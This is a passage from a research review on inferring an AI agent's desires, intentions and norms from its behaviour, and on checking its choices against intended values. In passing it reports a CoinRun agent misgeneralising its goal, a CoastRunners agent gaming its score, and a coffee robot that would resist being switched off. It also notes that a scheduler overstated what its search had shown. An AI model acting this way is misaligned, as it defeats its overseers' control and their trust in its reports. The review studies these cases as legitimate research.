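P(a|s) = exp(β × Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s,a')), summed over all the actions a' available in s

Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculated what an observer could learn from unlimited data of various kinds. Some of the data are comparisons, in which a judge says which of two stretches of behaviour is better.

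| Data | What remains uncertain about the reward |
|---|---|
| Full policy of an optimal agent | Anything that leaves the best actions in each state the same |
| Full policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | How the reward is spread over successive steps, and over the possible results of an action |
| Comparisons by a judge who errs more often on close calls | Only the reward for impossible moves |
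| Comparisons by a judge who never errs | At least the scale of the reward, and sometimes more |

The fallible judge is more informative because its error rate shows how close the two stretches are in value. The table assumes that the errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, which is unlikely with real judges.

An observer cannot always tell from behaviour whether an agent wants something for its own sake or only as a means. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for docking, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of an immediate one. From elsewhere in the room, driving to the dock and docking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A second robot earns 4.5 points for arriving at the dock and 5 for docking, with offsetting deductions for waiting there or leaving. Its total is also 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The first robot cares only about charging and the second also likes being at the dock, but they behave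 identically.

The other gap appears when an action has several possible results. The unlucky robot always sets off for its dock but gets stuck on a rug half the time. The drive might earn 10 points when the robot arrives and none when it gets stuck, or the reverse. Either way it earns 5 on average, so the robot behaves the same. If the owner removes the rug, the drive is worth 10 under the first reward and nothing under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action has different results in a new environment, a reward that fits all the old data could give it any value there. The proof requires that the reward for a move can depend on where the move ends.

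The best reply is that this uncertainty is mostly harmless as long as the environment stays the same. The rewards that fit the data from an environment usually lead to the same behaviour there, and data from several environments can narrow them down. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion about unchanged environments, but warn that even a slight error in the observer's model of how quickly the agent discounts later rewards, or of how the environment responds to actions, can badly distort the inferred reward. Such errors are likely with people, who do not discount the future at the constant rate that most of these methods assume.

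An observer who uses a policy graph avoids some of this trouble because they don't infer a reward, and the intention value requires no assumption about discounting. But the value describes the robot in the home where someone recorded it, and the graph gives no reason to expect the same intentions once the rug is gone.

### Side effects

Cleaning runs down a robot's battery. If an observer lists "run down the battery" as a desire, I_d(s) will be close to 1 whenever the robot starts a long job. If someone asks why the robot kept brushing, the software could answer that brushing furthers this desire. Montese's potential intention would not reveal the mistake, because a robot that cleans all day fulfils the supposed desire about as often as it can.

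*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates aims from side effects. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, provided that the other action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

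To apply this to the robot, suppose a clean floor is worth 10 to it, a drained battery is worth −2, and its only alternative to cleaning is staying at its dock.

| Option | Value to the robot |
|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 |
| Stay at the dock, with the battery certain to drain anyway | −2 |
| Stay at the dock, with the floor certain to become clean anyway | 10 |

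Staying put is as good for the robot as cleaning only if the floor is certain to become clean anyway. The clean floor is therefore the robot's reason for cleaning, and the drained battery is a side effect.

The formal definition covers several outcomes at once. An agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π' such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π', with Y fixed as π would have left it]

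and no smaller set would do. Here E[U] is the expected value to the agent, judged by its own beliefs about what causes what. The condition about smaller sets deals with agents that have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and no one of these would be enough for her. She intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because the inequality holds without it.

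An agent also intends the means to its goal. A robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, since it could skip either step if someone guaranteed the result. This matters because an inspector may object more to the means than to the end.

The definition excludes what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers side effects the agent foresees as almost certain. An inspector therefore has to check for foreseen harm separately, as in the case of the man who pumped poisoned water into the cistern.

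### Desires that coincide until conditions change

Two desires may lead to the same behaviour throughout an agent's training but to different behaviour later. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Normally, the player starts at the left end of the level and the coin is at the right end. Ward and colleagues recount that in 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent could still play, but it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent's skills carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not.

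A policy graph of the original levels would not have shown whether the agent desired to reach the coin or the end of the level. Whenever the agent reached the coin, it had also reached the end of the level, so the two desires would have had practically the same intention value in every state. Adding a predicate for the coin's position would not have helped, because the coin was at the end of every recorded level.

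The difference does not matter in the original levels, where either desire predicts what the agent will do. If conditions may change, the better remedy is to vary them during training. Agents trained with the coin in many different places learnt to pursue it wherever it was. Ward and colleagues later used these results to illustrate their account of intention. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of the first agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been enough of a reason for going there. The agent with varied training stopped heading for the end, so it had intended to get the coin.

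Varying the coin's position separates the coin from the end of the level, but not from everything else that correlates with it. If the coin is the only round object in the game, for example, the second agent may have learnt to pursue round objects rather than coins.

### Changing the environment

CoinRun illustrates a test that Ward and colleagues propose for agents whose values are unknown. The observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answers as their definition if the agent acts optimally whichever outcome is fixed and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. The optimality requirement also excludes the anti-rational robot, which the test could not otherwise distinguish from the rational robot because both would respond identically.

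To test the cleaning robot, its owner could have someone else clean the floor. A robot that wanted a clean floor would then stay at its dock, while one that wanted to run down its battery would set out anyway. A test using the battery is harder because removing it would stop both robots. The owner would instead have to make sure the battery will be empty by evening while leaving the robot able to clean until then.

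If the agent still acts the same way, the outcome was not a sufficient reason on its own, though it may have been one of several. For example, Alice might still give to charity even if she were certain to get the tax deduction anyway. To rule out an outcome, the observer has to fix it in combination with others, and ten outcomes have 1,023 combinations. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination was infeasible even in CoinRun.

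If the agent does change its behaviour, the intervention may have changed more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It complied, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made the model recognise what it was translating, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

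### Measuring goal-directedness

An observer can also ask how closely an agent's choices follow a proposed desire. Ward and colleagues note that their test suits a system better the more it resembles a rational agent, and the number β in the Boltzmann formula is one measure of this. Suppose that heading for the dock is worth 1 to a robot that wants to recharge, and staying in the room is worth 0. The robot would head for the dock half the time if β were 0, about 88% of the time if β were 2, and about 99% of the time if β were 5. The hesitant robot set off half the time, as it would by chance, so its β is 0. The unlucky robot always set off, so its β is as high as the data allow.

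A low value therefore counts against the agent steadily pursuing the desire, though it might still hold the desire and rank another one higher. A high value is much weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the desire. For example, the cleaning robot's choices would closely fit a desire to run down its battery, and the first CoinRun agent's choices would fit a desire for the coin as long as nobody moved the coin.

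Every agent also gets a perfect score for some reward. The greedy pair in the table of robots contains such a reward, which assigns 1 to whatever the agent does. The measure is informative only if the observer limits the candidates to desires worth knowing about, and a high score does not show that a desire belongs among them.

### Running the graph as an agent

Gimenez-Abalos describes a test of the policy graph in which a replica plays in the original agent's place. The replica represents each state by its predicates and chooses actions according to the graph. If it scores as well as the original, he argues, the graph must have captured the behaviour that matters to the task. He treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of how reliable the graph's explanations are.

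The replica may do worse than the agent because the predicates omit something the agent responds to, or because there were too few recordings. Gimenez-Abalos reports that with a simulated human partner, explanations became less reliable when the predicates lacked information needed for cooperation. If the replica scores almost as well as the agent, these faults are unlikely, at least where they would affect the score.

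A replica can match the original agent's score and still behave differently. Both agents in the cooking game receive the points for a delivered soup, so a replica that cooked the soup might earn as much as an original that served it. A replica of a cleaning robot could match the robot's score for clean floors while bumping into the furniture twice as often.

The larger problem is that the replica does not use the ascribed desires. The observer adds them to the graph after counting the states and actions, and the replica needs only the counts. Removing "recharge" from the list of desires, or adding "run down the battery", would not change the replica's score. Gimenez-Abalos wrote in 2024 that his team had not yet built replicas that take desires into account. A replica that pursued only the listed desires would be a better test, because a poor score could mean that a desire was missing from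 the list, and a good score would show that the list was sufficient for the task under the test conditions.

### Desires that nobody listed

An observer has to suspect that something matters before testing it, whether by holding the state of the floor constant, measuring how closely a robot pursues its dock, or moving a coin. Some desires also show only in rare conditions. If a robot behaves differently during a power cut, tests without a power cut won't reveal the difference.

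The policy graph gives a partial warning, since long stretches without an ascribed intention suggest that a desire is missing. But Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that with enough desires and a low commitment threshold, an observer could probably explain every moment and often be wrong.

Leaving a desire off the list also doesn't always lower coverage noticeably. In Montese and colleagues' traffic recordings, coverage would have been almost the same if an inspector had never thought to list "ignore a stop sign", because the car nearly always had a safe intention at the same time.

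## How can an agent's choices be checked against intended values?

Suppose an inspector has found that a self-driving car intends to take the fast route past a school to save time. To judge the car, she still needs a standard that comes from outside it.

Researchers call the match between a system's conduct and such a standard *value alignment*. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of the term were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. They define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. This definition suits a company that maintains its cars for years, but an inspector still has to decide whether a particular car passes at the time of inspection.

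### Aligned with what?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates the technical problem of making a machine follow a standard from the normative problem of choosing the standard. He discusses six candidate standards and finds difficulties with each. The table applies the standards to a car and its passenger.

| The car is aligned with the passenger's... | What it does | Main difficulty |
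|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the passenger literally says | "As fast as you can" permits running red lights |
| Expressed intentions | What the passenger means | The passenger may mean to do something harmful or ill-informed |
| Revealed preferences | What the passenger's past behaviour suggests | Past behaviour includes bad habits and very few emergencies |
| Informed preferences | What the passenger would want if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to harm others |
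| Interests | What is best for the passenger | It may be bad for pedestrians |
| Values, or those of society | What it morally ought to do by those values | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Whether an agent counts as aligned can depend on what it is checked against. Gabriel mentions an agent that learnt to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. The agent was aligned with its instructions but not with the intentions behind them.

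Gabriel favours values, partly because they leave room for the other candidates. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. A car that followed this principle would let the passenger choose the destination but would not endanger a child to get there sooner. Gabriel also argues that a machine cannot learn what is right purely from what people do, because people may be mistaken. Their preferences also adapt to their circumstances, so residents who have lived beside a dangerous road for years may no longer expect a safe one.

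### Values as preferences between states

To check an agent by calculation, the inspector needs values in numerical form. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) represents a value by the states of the world it makes someone prefer. Prf_v(s, s') is how much a person prefers state s' to state s with respect to value v. The number runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if s' is better. For instance, someone who values gender equality prefers a state in which men and women earn the same.

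Cranefield and colleagues' care robot used values to choose its own plans, but Sierra and colleagues use them to judge norms from outside. A norm changes what can happen. With a 20% income tax, for example, payday leads to a state in which the worker has less money. To measure how well a norm n fits a value, they take every path that is possible under the norm and average the change in preference over all the steps:

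Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf_v(s, s') over every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

A positive result means the norm promotes the value, and a negative result means the norm works against it. Subtracting one norm's result from another's shows which norm fits the value better. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, researchers often use functions that give how far a norm promotes a value but, with the exception of Sierra and colleagues, seldom formalise them. Montes and Sierra (2020) applied the model to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate.

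*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the formula and applies it to a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays safe and nothing changes, so the norm's alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", the car can go from safe to unsafe, a change of −0.2, and then have an accident, a further −0.4. Barez and Torr give an average of about −0.22 over four possible paths, so driving slowly is better aligned with safety. The figure can't be checked because they don't list the paths.

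Barez and Torr's formula also differs slightly from the original. Sierra and colleagues average over all the steps pooled together, whereas Barez and Torr average each path first and then average the paths. Suppose one drive has two steps and ends in the accident, and another has eight steps in which nothing changes. Pooling gives −0.6 ÷ 10 = −0.06. Averaging path by path gives (−0.3 + 0) ÷ 2 = −0.15, because the short drive counts as much as the long one.

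Both formulas measure change, so they can miss time spent in a bad state. If returning from unsafe to safe is worth +0.2, a car that does something dangerous and then returns to safety scores 0, the same as a car that was never in danger. Sierra and colleagues suggest that variation in preferences along a path might also matter.

They also give all paths equal weight, however unlikely, and propose using probabilities where someone knows them. For an opaque agent, a policy graph could supply these. An inspector could then score the agent's own behaviour instead of a norm:

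Alignment with v = Σ P(s) × P(a|s) × P(s'|a,s) × Prf_v(s, s')

Any faults in the graph, such as a missing predicate for pedestrians, would carry over to the result. Neither formula has much evidence behind it yet, and Barez and Torr acknowledge that theirs has not been tested empirically.

### What counts as safe, and how much safety matters

Two people who disagree about a car's route may mean different things by safety, or they may mean the same thing but differ on how important it is. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. The *grounding* of a value is how well each option serves it in a particular setting. The *value system* is how much each value counts when values conflict, represented by weights that add up to 1.

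In an invented example with two routes, speed has a weight of 0.3 and safety has a weight of 0.7. The routes' scores for speed and safety are the grounding, and the weights are the value system.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.10 |
| Slow | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = +0.18 |

The slow route is the right choice. If the car takes the fast one, the inspector can work out which weights would have led to that choice. The fast route gains 0.7 on speed and loses 0.7 on safety, so it scores higher overall only if speed weighs more than 0.5. If the car really does choose by adding up these weighted scores, taking the fast route shows only that its weight on speed is above 0.5.

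Other choices can narrow the range. Suppose that on another trip the faster route gains only 0.4 on speed and loses 0.8 on safety, and the car takes the slower one. The weight on speed must then be less than about 0.67. Given both choices, it is between 0.5 and 0.67, well above the intended 0.3.

Without such calculations, an observer may misjudge an agent's values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A congested city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a slightly slower motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The traveller takes the motorway because its weighted total is −5.4, compared with −5.6 for the city route. Someone who saw only this choice might think the traveller cared more about sustainability than efficiency.

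### Learning the scores and the weights

Writing down a score for every situation would take too long, and the designer might get many scores wrong. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn the grounding from comparisons and the weights from behaviour.

For the grounding, experts compare pairs of *trajectories*, which are records of an agent's states and actions over a whole run. For each value, they give a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first trajectory, τ, serves it than the second, τ':

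y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ')))

A(τ) is the trajectory's total score on the value. If two drives are equally safe, y is 0.5, and if the first scores one point higher, y is 0.73. A neural network assigns a score to each action in each state, and training adjusts the network until its totals reproduce the experts' numbers.

Weighing safety against speed requires knowing how much safer one drive is than another, which a simple ranking would not show. Demonstrations of perfectly safe driving would not be enough either, because they don't show which of two unsafe drives is worse. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits the comparisons perfectly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, its totals differ from the true ones only by a constant. The network's totals will then rank those trajectories correctly under any set of weights.

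The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes how an agent with those weights would behave. It then compares how often that agent and the observed one take each action in each state, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A policy graph contains the observed frequencies, so the method could in principle apply to an opaque agent, as long as the graph also covers the actions that agents with other weights would take.

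In one of two simulations by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The learnt grounding agreed with the true one on at least 98.7% of test comparisons, and the learnt weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

The other simulation uses 714 road segments from Shanghai, where drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm again reproduced the drivers' routes, but not always their weights:

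| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learnt weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row gives no weight to sustainability, but the learnt weights give it some. On these roads, fuel consumption and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so extra weight on one can make up for less on the other. An inspector should therefore compare the choices that the inferred and intended weights lead to, rather than fail a car merely because the weights differ. The comparison should include roads where fuel consumption and travel time do not rise and fall together.

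These simulations had favourable conditions. The comparisons came from the true scores, not from people, and the researchers fitted the weights to each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its trips. The agents also chose by their values and considered other things only to break ties. Real data would be noisier, and people could probably give only rough ratings.

The same approach can be used for a population whose members agree on what safety is but not on how much it matters. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) learns one shared grounding and a separate value system for each cluster of similar agents. Its algorithm assigns each agent to the value system that best predicts its preferences, improves the scores and weights, asks some agents about new trajectories, then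 repeats these steps.

The algorithm was tested on a car task with 28 simulated agents, who had 14 different weightings of achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. It settled on four to six clusters and reproduced 90.8% of the agents' overall preferences. It reproduced 88.3% of their judgements about safety but only 74.8% of those about comfort, compared with 75.0% and 64.9% for an older method. All the agents shared one meaning of comfort, so the errors about comfort came from the learning, not from disagreement. In a real population, an inspector might not be able to tell learning errors from disagreement. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) used a real dataset, but for single decisions instead of sequences of actions.

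### From an observed intention to a verdict

For the car and the school, the whole check would go like this:

1. **Establish the intention.** A policy graph gives the car a 0.9 probability of taking the fast route. When roadworks make that route slower, the car stops using it, which suggests that speed was the reason.
2. **Find out what the car could do and what it expected.** If the slow route was closed, the choice says nothing about the car's priorities. The expected results include side effects, such as danger to children.
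3. **Score the options.** The grounding has to come from the people whose standard it is. If it came from the car's own behaviour, the car would be helping to set the standard for its own test.
4. **Apply the intended weights.** With 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on safety, the slow route is right.
5. **Compare and look for the fault.** The car took the fast route, so it failed. Its choices on other trips suggest that it gives speed too much weight.

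The second step also covers the car's beliefs. If the car had not detected the school, it might have given the fast route a safety score of +0.2 instead of −0.4. The route's total would then be 0.32, and the car would choose it even with exactly the intended weights. The car would need better sensors, and changing its priorities could make its choices worse in other situations.

Passing a test only narrows the range of weights the car might have. If the car takes the slow route, its weight on speed is below 0.5, which is consistent with the intended 0.3 but also with 0.45. On a road where the faster route gains 0.9 on speed and loses 0.6 on safety, a car with a weight of 0.45 would take the faster route, while a car with the intended weight would not. A careful test would include trips where the intended weights only slightly favor one route over the other.

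### Disputed meanings and units

The verdict in the example depends heavily on the fast route's safety score. If it were 0 instead of −0.4, the two routes would tie, and if it were any higher, the fast route would win. A manufacturer that counts only harm to passengers might set the score at +0.1, and the car would pass. Parents at the school would reject that score, even if they agreed that safety should have a weight of 0.7.

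Such disputes are easy to overlook because everyone uses the same word. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which found that the documents converged on principles such as fairness but differed substantially in how they interpreted them. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) argued that the field had no foundational computational model of human values, and proposed one based on social psychology. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues draw on that paper for the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal share of the workload. With a formal grounding, people can at least see which of these meanings they are arguing about. But learning a single grounding requires people to nearly agree, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people in a multicultural society may not.

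A specification such as "safety counts for 70%" is also incomplete without units for the scores. If someone divided all the safety scores in the example by three, the fast route would win by 0.09 to 0.04 with the weights unchanged.

### Values that cannot be added up

A weighted total implies that a large enough gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. Many people would deny this when the loss is a child's life. Philosophers call values *incommensurable* if no common scale can measure them. Sierra and colleagues concede that judging values by their consequences eventually requires a common scale, though not any particular way of combining the scores.

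Rights are the clearest difficulty. Gabriel describes them as claims that resist aggregation and rule out doing certain things to a person, whatever the total benefit. An inspector could represent a right as a limit, for example by rejecting any route with a safety score below −0.3 before adding up the scores. The fast route would then fail whatever the weights. Limits are harder to apply when every option breaks one, as when a car can't stop in time and has to swerve towards someone. The inspector would then need a rule for which breach is worse, which brings back some of the comparison the limit was meant to avoid.

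### Averages that hide rare harms

An average score can look good even if the agent occasionally does something terrible. Suppose the agent scores +0.1 on safety for 999 trips out of 1,000, and on the other trip it kills a pedestrian and scores −1. The average is still about +0.099. Because the scale stops at −1, the death offsets only ten ordinary trips.

Averaging over a long trip dilutes harm in the same way. In Barez and Torr's example, going from safe to unsafe to an accident averages −0.3 per step. If 100 uneventful steps come first, the average is −0.006, so someone comparing the two averages might think the same accident was fifty times less serious.

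The inspector may also never see the harm. Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling paths at random when a world has too many to list. If one path in 10,000 ends in a death, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. Reporting the worst result alongside the average would help with harms that are in the sample. To find harms that the sample missed, the inspector has to look for dangerous situations deliberately, for instance by putting a simulated child in the road.

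### Whose values count

The people affected by the car will weigh safety differently even if they agree on what it means. Suppose that 70 of 100 residents put a weight of 0.6 on speed and the other 30, who mostly walk, put 0.1 on it. The average weight is 0.45, which favors the slow route, but the fast route would win a vote by 70 to 30. Barez and Torr acknowledge that the choice between methods such as averaging and voting can change the verdict. Sierra and colleagues add that the result may also depend on whether each person's values are combined before or after combining across people. Simple averages avoid this problem.

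Gabriel considers three ways of choosing principles fairly:

- People with different moral outlooks could look for principles they already share, such as human rights. These rule out some conduct but say little about how much time a given gain in safety is worth.
- People could ask what they would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Someone who might turn out to be either a passenger or a child outside the school would probably want the car to be careful.
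- People could combine their individual views by voting or some other formal method. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that every such method violates some condition that seems reasonable.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a separate value system for each group, which at least keeps a minority's priorities from being averaged away. A car could then drive differently for different passengers. But every trip also affects the pedestrians outside the school, and the car can take only one route, so separate value systems don't settle whose priorities should decide it.

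## Can an explanation show that a norm made the agent give up a desire?

People sometimes give an agent rules instead of leaving it to weigh safety or quiet for itself. Suppose the household robot's owner has forbidden noise near the bedroom after ten at night, and the robot has never vacuumed the hall at that hour. The rule may be the reason, or the robot may have no desire to vacuum so late, or its night-time power setting may be too weak to run the vacuum. The owner sees the same record, with no violations, in all three cases. A fourth possibility is that the norm never applied, which may be why Montese and colleagues found no intentions about stop signs in the night-time traffic recordings.

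To show that the norm made the robot give up vacuuming, the owner has to establish that the robot wanted to vacuum, could have done so, and would have done so without the norm. Gimenez-Abalos left for later work the question of why norms lead an agent to discard desires after deliberation. Researchers who build norms into their agents have made more progress on this question.

### How a norm enters an agent

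*Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) lists the parts of a norm: whom it addresses, when it starts and stops applying, which states it regulates, whether it obliges, permits or forbids, and any rewards and punishments. An explanation may need to mention any of these. For instance, if the robot vacuums at 9:55, the relevant fact is that the norm was not yet in force.

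A designer can use a norm as a filter that removes forbidden options before the agent chooses. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* describes one such design, NoA, whose agents can always comply because they have no goals or values of their own that might conflict with the norms. A NoA agent could report that a plan was forbidden, but it would have no conflicting desire to give up.

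Norms can also create goals. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg proposed an extended BDI model that stores norms and obligations separately from desires and lets all three create goals. In *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems* (Cranefield and Dignum, 2019), a care robot should ask a man whether he wants coffee before making it. If the robot stored only the goal of asking, nobody could tell whether the goal came from a norm or from the robot's own desires.

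Other designs attach a penalty to breaking a norm, and the agent weighs that penalty against what it would gain. Finally, a rule may define what an act counts as. In Cranefield and Dignum's scenario, reading the newspaper with the man counts as entertaining him. Similarly, vacuuming with the bedroom door closed might not count as noise near the bedroom. Revising such a rule would let the owner change what the robot may do while the prohibition stayed the same, and an explanation that cited only the prohibition would leave out the change.

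Winikoff builds his explanations from desires, beliefs and valuings, so they have no separate place for norms. His software could present the norm as a failed condition (it was after ten) or as a preference for quiet, but the owner would not learn that someone had forbidden the noise.

### The same rules in a different order

*The BOID architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adds obligations to an agent's beliefs, intentions and desires. These components can conflict, and *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) classifies agents by how they resolve the conflicts.

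A simplified version shows how. The agent goes through its components in a fixed order and accepts each item unless it contradicts something already accepted. At 10:30 at night, the robot has these items:

- Belief (B): vacuuming the hall makes noise near the bedroom
- Obligation (O): make no noise near the bedroom
- Desire (D): vacuum the hall
- Intention (I): in some cases, a plan to vacuum the hall that it adopted at nine

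| Order, highest first | Without an earlier plan | With the plan from nine o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| B, O, I, D | Stays quiet | Drops the plan and stays quiet |
| B, I, O, D | Stays quiet | Vacuums |
| B, D, O, I | Vacuums | Vacuums |
| O, D, B, I | Vacuums, and gives up the belief that this is noisy | The same |

A robot with the order B, O, I, D is *realistic*, because its beliefs come first, and *social*, because its obligations outrank its desires. An observer could tell it apart from the robot below it only by seeing what happens when ten o'clock strikes in the middle of a plan, because they otherwise behave the same. The robot in the last row engages in wishful thinking. It keeps both the norm and the desire by rejecting an inconvenient fact, but it looks to its owner as if it broke the rule on purpose. Broersen and colleagues included feedback loops so that an agent considers all the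 effects of its actions before committing to them.

With a record of this process, software can tell the owner that the robot wanted to vacuum, believed that this would be noisy, and ranks obligations above desires. A fixed order is crude, though, because in the first row even the most trivial obligation overrides the most urgent desire. *BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) revises the architecture to make explicit the reasoning an agent uses to adopt goals, rank them and form intentions.

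### Changing the act or changing the norm

Software that plans with explicit norms can test a norm's influence by replanning under different conditions. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, did this with a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty rules, most of them about the nurses' preferences. A schedule loses points for each rule it breaks, and the program looks for one that avoids these penalties.

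When a user asks why a nurse, Zelda, had 3 February off, the software forbids that day off, draws up a new schedule and checks which rules the new schedule breaks. Zelda prefers her first weekly day off to be a Saturday, and the new schedule doesn't give her this, so the software gives that as the reason. When the user asks why another nurse, Howard, did not work the day shift on 8 February, the software assigns him to that shift. A third nurse, Yanni, then has to work at night although she prefers days.

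The answer about Howard goes further than the search results support. The search for the best schedule would not finish, so the program stopped after five seconds without a new result and used the latest schedule it had. The user was still told that "all possible schedules would violate policies". A longer search might have found a schedule that broke no rule, in which case no norm stood in Howard's way. The answer includes a note that other schedules might break different policies, but it doesn't mention the possibility that one might break none.

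Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. For each explanation, nine said it made sense without rereading. Five wanted more information about Howard, and one of them asked for all the reasons instead of the note. A survey this small can show little more than that the wording is readable.

Even a correct answer of this kind shows only that a norm ruled out an alternative. The user suggested giving Howard the day shift, which the scheduler never wanted to do. To find out whether a norm suppressed one of the agent's own desires, the user has to remove the norm and leave the agent free to choose.

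*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg et al., 2019) describes a planning agent that allows this. Its norms are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually be true, and it translates them into ordinary English to explain its behaviour. A user can talk to the agent to add or remove a norm, or ask it to suppose that a norm were different. The agent then works out what it would do and answers further questions about that imagined plan. If the household robot could do this, its owner might say, "Suppose you may make noise after ten." If the robot would then vacuum the hall, it had given up vacuuming because of the norm.

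Temporal logic may not suit norms. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues that it can model what agents do over time, but that researchers have neglected the question of whether it represents obligations soundly. For example, once a robot has made noise after ten, the statement "the robot never makes noise after ten" is permanently false, but the norm against making noise stays in force and may now require the robot to stop.

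### Inferring norms from conduct

A newcomer to a group often has to work out the norms by watching. According to *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), one popular method is for the newcomer to wait for a signal that another agent has violated a norm, then learn the norm from the situation where the violation occurred. This fails when everyone complies, because there are no violations to signal. In the paper's method, the newcomer instead uses the plans that other agents seem to be following, and looks for states that resemble prohibited or obligatory ones.

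Stephen Cranefield and others have used Bayes' rule for the same purpose. The rule updates the probability of a norm according to how much more or less likely the observed behaviour is if the norm exists than if it doesn't. Suppose a new robot in a block of flats assigns a 10% probability to the norm against late noise. It assumes that its neighbours would vacuum late on half of all nights without the norm and on 5% of nights with it. Each quiet night then multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. The probability is about 73% after five quiet nights and nearly 99% after ten.

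An observer can't infer both the desire and the norm from the same quiet nights, so the result depends on what the observer assumes the neighbours want. If they would vacuum late on only 5% of nights anyway, each quiet night multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, and a year of quiet nights would leave the probability at 10%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, apply this kind of inference to games with many agents. Each learner assumes that the others plan to comply with a shared set of norms and act as if they knew those norms for certain, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes about the norms. But if a neighbour vacuums at eleven because nobody told them the rule, the learner treats this as evidence that there is no rule.

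The learner also saves computing time by updating its belief in each norm separately, estimating how likely the other agents' actions would be if that norm were the only one. For example, the norms "no noise near the bedroom after ten" and "no robots in the hall after ten" both predict an empty hall, so seeing one makes both norms more probable. A newcomer that only wants to stay out of trouble can obey both. Citing both is less satisfactory as an explanation, because one of them may not exist. Seeing a robot quietly mop the hall at eleven would be evidence against the norm banning robots there.

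### Why policy graphs leave out prohibitions

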